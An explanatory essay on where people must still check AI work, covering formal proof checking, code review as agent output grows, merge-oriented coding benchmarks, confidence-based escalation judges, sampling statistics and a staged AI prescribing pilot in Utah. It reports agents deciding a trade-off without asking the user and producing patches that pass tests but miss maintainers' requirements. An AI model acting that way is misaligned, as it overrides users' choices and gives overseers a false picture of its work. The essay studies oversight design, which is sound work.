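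Rubinstein has started writing an explanation with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second draft, from November 22, has 265 pages and covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses stated in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of the thirteen outright. For now the draft shows how parts of the argument fit together, but a reader who wants certainty still has to rely on the Lean code.

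A proof written in prose is also much harder to check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had attempted to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after it became public, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. An expert must still judge whether each reported problem is real and whether the author can repair it, whereas a kernel accepts or rejects a formal proof without that judgement.

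A formal proof that Lean accepts can differ from the written proof published with it. An AI that translates a written proof into Lean succeeds once Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty or ambiguous step with a different argument that works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof that OpenAI published. This does not refute the formal theorem, but it means that Lean's acceptance of the formal proof gives no assurance about the written argument.

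Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether a program will ever finish. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a method that works in every case. People can still carefully compare a particular paper with its formal proof, and an author can remove an ambiguity by saying what was meant. Until somebody has compared the two proofs, readers should treat the written one as unchecked, even if Lean has verified the theorem.

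## What people still have to check

The checks on the Riemann hypothesis relied on experts who had already agreed that Mathlib's formal statement was the right one. Verifiers in every field leave similar work to people, who have to decide what they want, check that the specification matches that, measure how often the verifiers are wrong, and authorise irreversible actions. Some of this work needs people in principle, and some needs them only because current models are not good enough.

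### Four tasks, and why they fall to people

Choosing between goals requires a person in principle, because there is no right answer until someone entitled to choose has done so. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, describe an agent that had to pick the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups. One setting raised accuracy from 70% to 80% but lowered recall, the share of relevant cases that the program finds, from 100% to 33%. The plan did not specify which mattered more, and the agent chose accuracy without asking. When the researchers added a review step, the agent asked the user, who also chose accuracy, though nothing in the plan could have established that this was the right choice.

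People have to check that a specification expresses the choice mostly because current models can't do so reliably. A better model would have noticed that the rule "check-in no earlier than arrival" lets a traveller's hotel booking start two days late. But if a request is ambiguous, only the person who made it can settle what it meant, so people will still have to do a small part of this checking however good models become.

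To measure verifiers' error rates, developers need a source of truth outside the verifiers, because several verifiers can agree by making the same mistake. That source need not be a person. For example, a bank record can show whether a refund arrived. Developers need people's verdicts when correctness depends on human judgement, such as whether an explanation was clear, or when nobody has yet built a better way to check.

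A person who authorises an irreversible action may notice something that the verifiers missed, though this advantage may disappear as AI systems improve. Someone must also answer for the result, and Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, argue that a computer system cannot bear legal or moral responsibility. A person would therefore be needed even if the model never made mistakes, but would not have to approve every action. For example, a laboratory validates an analyser against reference samples, takes responsibility for using it, and then relies on its readings without rechecking each one.

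### Work that passes the tests but falls short

Software projects give the clearest evidence that passing automatic checks is not enough, because their maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports on agent-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers would reject roughly half of them, even after adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not revise their work in response to comments, so current agents with feedback may do much better.

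Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion it must meet to be merged. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

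Each verifier checks a different aspect of the agent's work. Ordinary tests check what the code does. A model may first adapt these tests to the names the agent chose, so that they don't reject a valid solution just because its names differ. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail, because a test that passes on the faulty code cannot detect the fault. Programs also check that the agent changed only what it needed to, and a model judges readability.

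In one task, the agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, so testing the output would not reveal the difference. The maintainer had made this a blocker because the first line would be separated from the rest if somebody later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text.

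Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Many of its criteria concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for a newer model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. These scores are weighted, so they are not the share of solutions a maintainer would merge.

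Programs and model judges applied the grading criteria, and no maintainer read the agents' patches during grading. The benchmark is therefore also evidence that people can write down much of what ordinary tests leave out, though this took at least 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version. Human review is imperfect too. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition used a reference solution that differs from the change the project had merged, and its reviewers often found cases that the merged code didn't handle.

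Sun and colleagues tested whether models can find such gaps after the work is done. In one test, they deleted 484 requirements from the documents describing 100 software projects. Models then had to search the code for important behaviour that the documents no longer mentioned. Eight models scored between 0.12 and 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In another test, the researchers planted 500 changes that contradicted the documentation, five in each of 100 projects. One kind of change was to score answers by similarity of meaning when the documentation requires an exact match. Every changed project still passed its existing tests, but a new test written for each change confirmed that it was real. The researchers told the models that each project had exactly five changes, yet the models' scores for explaining them ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. Most of the models ran with little or no reasoning,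 so they could probably do better with more. The researchers also chose changes that the existing tests would miss, so the results do not show how often agents make such changes on their own.

### Review when output doubles

Agents now write code faster than people can read it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that set a target in June 2025 of doubling each engineer's output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes per developer had risen 2.09-fold. The total number of changes had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The company made up most of the difference with automated review:

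| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it supports little more than that. Developers have to notice a problem and undo the change, rather than repair it, for it to count as a revert. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems. Reverts also miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and faults that stay hidden for months.

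The totals also grew, even though the share stayed flat. The researchers estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many changes overall as before, 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. More reassuringly, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature.

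Human review is also declining in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations and measures how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI and was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with them. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it may come from a few very productive people. Among "fleet operators", contributors whose work shows heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

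In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand code changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. This saves time, but if the AI overlooks a problem, the reviewer may never look at the relevant code.

The number of reviews does not measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, and the few experiments on this are discouraging. Only 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers caught a dangerous command. If five such people had checked the command independently, there would still have been a 48% chance that all five missed it. Rosset and colleagues' annotators changed their labels after reading a model's verdict, and they may have been deferring to it. Lotz and Wenzel warn of "automation complacency", a well-documented tendency to confirm an automated decision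 instead of questioning it. A person's second opinion is therefore weaker evidence if they have already seen the model's verdict.

### Choosing what a person sees

If people can read only part of an agent's work, a model can pick out the parts that most need their attention. Sun and colleagues tested this on real coding sessions. In half of them, the agent had made a decision that the user should have had a chance to check. The researchers gave each model either the raw record or a version in which a program had grouped the evidence by task and linked each request to the agent's actions and replies. The table shows how often each model raised an alert:

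| Model and input | Sessions with a decision to check | Sessions without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, raw record | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, organised evidence | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3, raw record | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3, organised evidence | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3, raw record | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3, organised evidence | 54% | 16% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sessions contain such a decision. With organised evidence, GLM-5.3 would flag 198 sessions, including 54 of the 100, and miss the other 46. A user who read 198 sessions at random would find only about 20 such decisions, just over a third as many. GPT-5.6 Luna would miss only six, but the user would have to read 850 sessions. These figures are rough because each underlying percentage comes from only 50 sessions.

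A verifier can also show a reviewer which steps to check within a single run. In *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025), people define what each agent in a system should do and label examples of its work, and a classifier trained on those labels flags the steps that probably went wrong. In one arithmetic problem, an agent had to subtract 3 eggs from 16 and answered 5, and the next two agents produced nothing. A reviewer who knows that the error began with the subtraction can correct it without reading the whole run.

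Another approach is to let a judge decide the cases it is confident about and pass on the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed such a rule, with a guarantee, for judges that compare two pieces of text. The cheapest judge gives a verdict if its confidence reaches a threshold λ. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If the strongest judge is not confident enough either, the system gives no verdict, and a person can decide. The developer chooses α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and the method sets each threshold so that

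P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky set of labelled examples makes the threshold too low.

To set a threshold, the developer collects examples that people have already judged. A program starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the examples above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. It lowers the threshold until the bound exceeds the target α, then returns to the last threshold that passed. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At one threshold, the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the 200 examples above it. The observed rate is 6% and the bound is about 8.8%, so the program continues. At the next threshold, the judge disagrees on 27 of 300 examples. The observed rate of 9% is still below the target, but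 the bound is about 11.5%, so the program keeps the previous threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested the effect of this margin on judging which of two summaries was better. They set a target of 90% agreement and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data. When they set GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of the trials. Their full method, which includes the margin, met it in 90.8% and gave a verdict on 55.7% of the cases.

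The method also needs a good measure of confidence, because the judges' own estimates were much too high. The researchers instead showed each judge examples of several people's past preferences, had it predict what each person would prefer, and averaged the predictions. Confidence is low if the predictions differ from person to person.

The guarantee covers how often the judge agrees with people, who can be wrong, and it applies only to cases like the labelled ones. It is also an average, so a judge could agree with people 90% of the time overall and still be wrong about every case of a rare and dangerous kind. Most importantly for a developer, no person reviews the cases that the judge decides confidently, so catching its confident mistakes requires checking some of the accepted cases at random.

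### How many random checks are enough

Suppose a share r of the work that the verifiers accept is wrong. If a person checks n accepted cases at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate after a clean result:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean checks, the developer can therefore conclude that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 250 hours of work at five minutes each. If the sample does contain errors, it has to be larger:

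| Errors found | Checks needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The developer should fix the sample size in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes a false conclusion more likely.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only half, the developer needs 6,000 clean checks. If they catch 13.6%, the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, the developer needs about 22,000. Planting known errors in the sample is a simple way to measure how many the reviewers catch.

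A random sample also contains few examples of rare actions. If large payments make up 1% of an agent's work, 3,000 checks will include only about 30 of them, enough to show that the error rate is below 10%, but not that it is much lower. Sampling high-risk actions separately and more heavily works better. The developer also has to repeat the checks after replacing the generator, because a verifier's error rates depend on which generator's work it is checking.

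### How far a judge can replace human labels

A judge can assess thousands of cases for the price of a few human labels, but its acceptance rate is a biased estimate of how often the agent succeeds. If a developer knows the judge's true and false positive rates, the correction is

success rate = (acceptance rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of an agent's successful work (its true positive rate, or TPR) and 20% of its failed work (its false positive rate, or FPR). If the judge accepts 41% of the work overall, the agent's success rate is 30%. If the FPR is actually 30%, the success rate is only 18%, so correcting for the judge's mistakes requires accurate error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes both rates in its estimates and can let them differ between kinds of output. According to the paper, most evaluations either treat the judge's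 verdicts as the truth or rely on rough corrections.

Human labels can supply the correction directly. People label a random sample, the judge assesses that sample and a much larger set, and the developer uses the labelled cases to correct the judge's average. With unlimited judge verdicts, the best linear correction reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision to

labels with the judge / labels without it = 1 − ρ²

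where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Then ρ² is 0.39, so 610 labels do the work of 1,000. This is a modest saving for a judge that is right nine times out of ten.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is assessing, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. A more accurate judge can save much more. In the same example, a judge with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% would reduce the number needed from 1,000 to about 100. But developers are least likely to have a better judge for their newest and strongest models, which they most need to measure.

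### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can begin with a person approving every action and relax this as evidence accumulates. Utah is doing so in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026):

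1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

If the first 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3%. After 500 without an error, it is 0.6%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take another 2,500 clean checks, or about two years and five months with a weekly sample of 20. These bounds hold only if the physicians notice every bad prescription.

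The biggest change comes at the 101st patient, because from then on a physician can discover a mistake only after the AI has issued the prescription. Whether a possible error rate of 3% is low enough for that step depends on how much harm an error could do. The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments, which patients can stop using. The same schedule would be much harder to justify for a drug with permanent side effects. More data can make the risk estimate more precise, but people still have to decide how much risk to accept.

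The pilot's task is also narrow, so past cases are a fair guide to future ones. A general-purpose agent may receive a different task each time. Lotz and Wenzel suggest validating each tool that such an agent uses, as a laboratory does with an analyser. People would still have to review which tools the agent chose and what inputs it gave them. This review is quicker if the agent links each step to its source, because a person can then check a doubtful step without reconstructing the whole run.

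An organisation can relax oversight for one kind of action at a time and still require prior approval for actions it cannot undo. He et al. recommend that software companies decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and track which code people no longer read.
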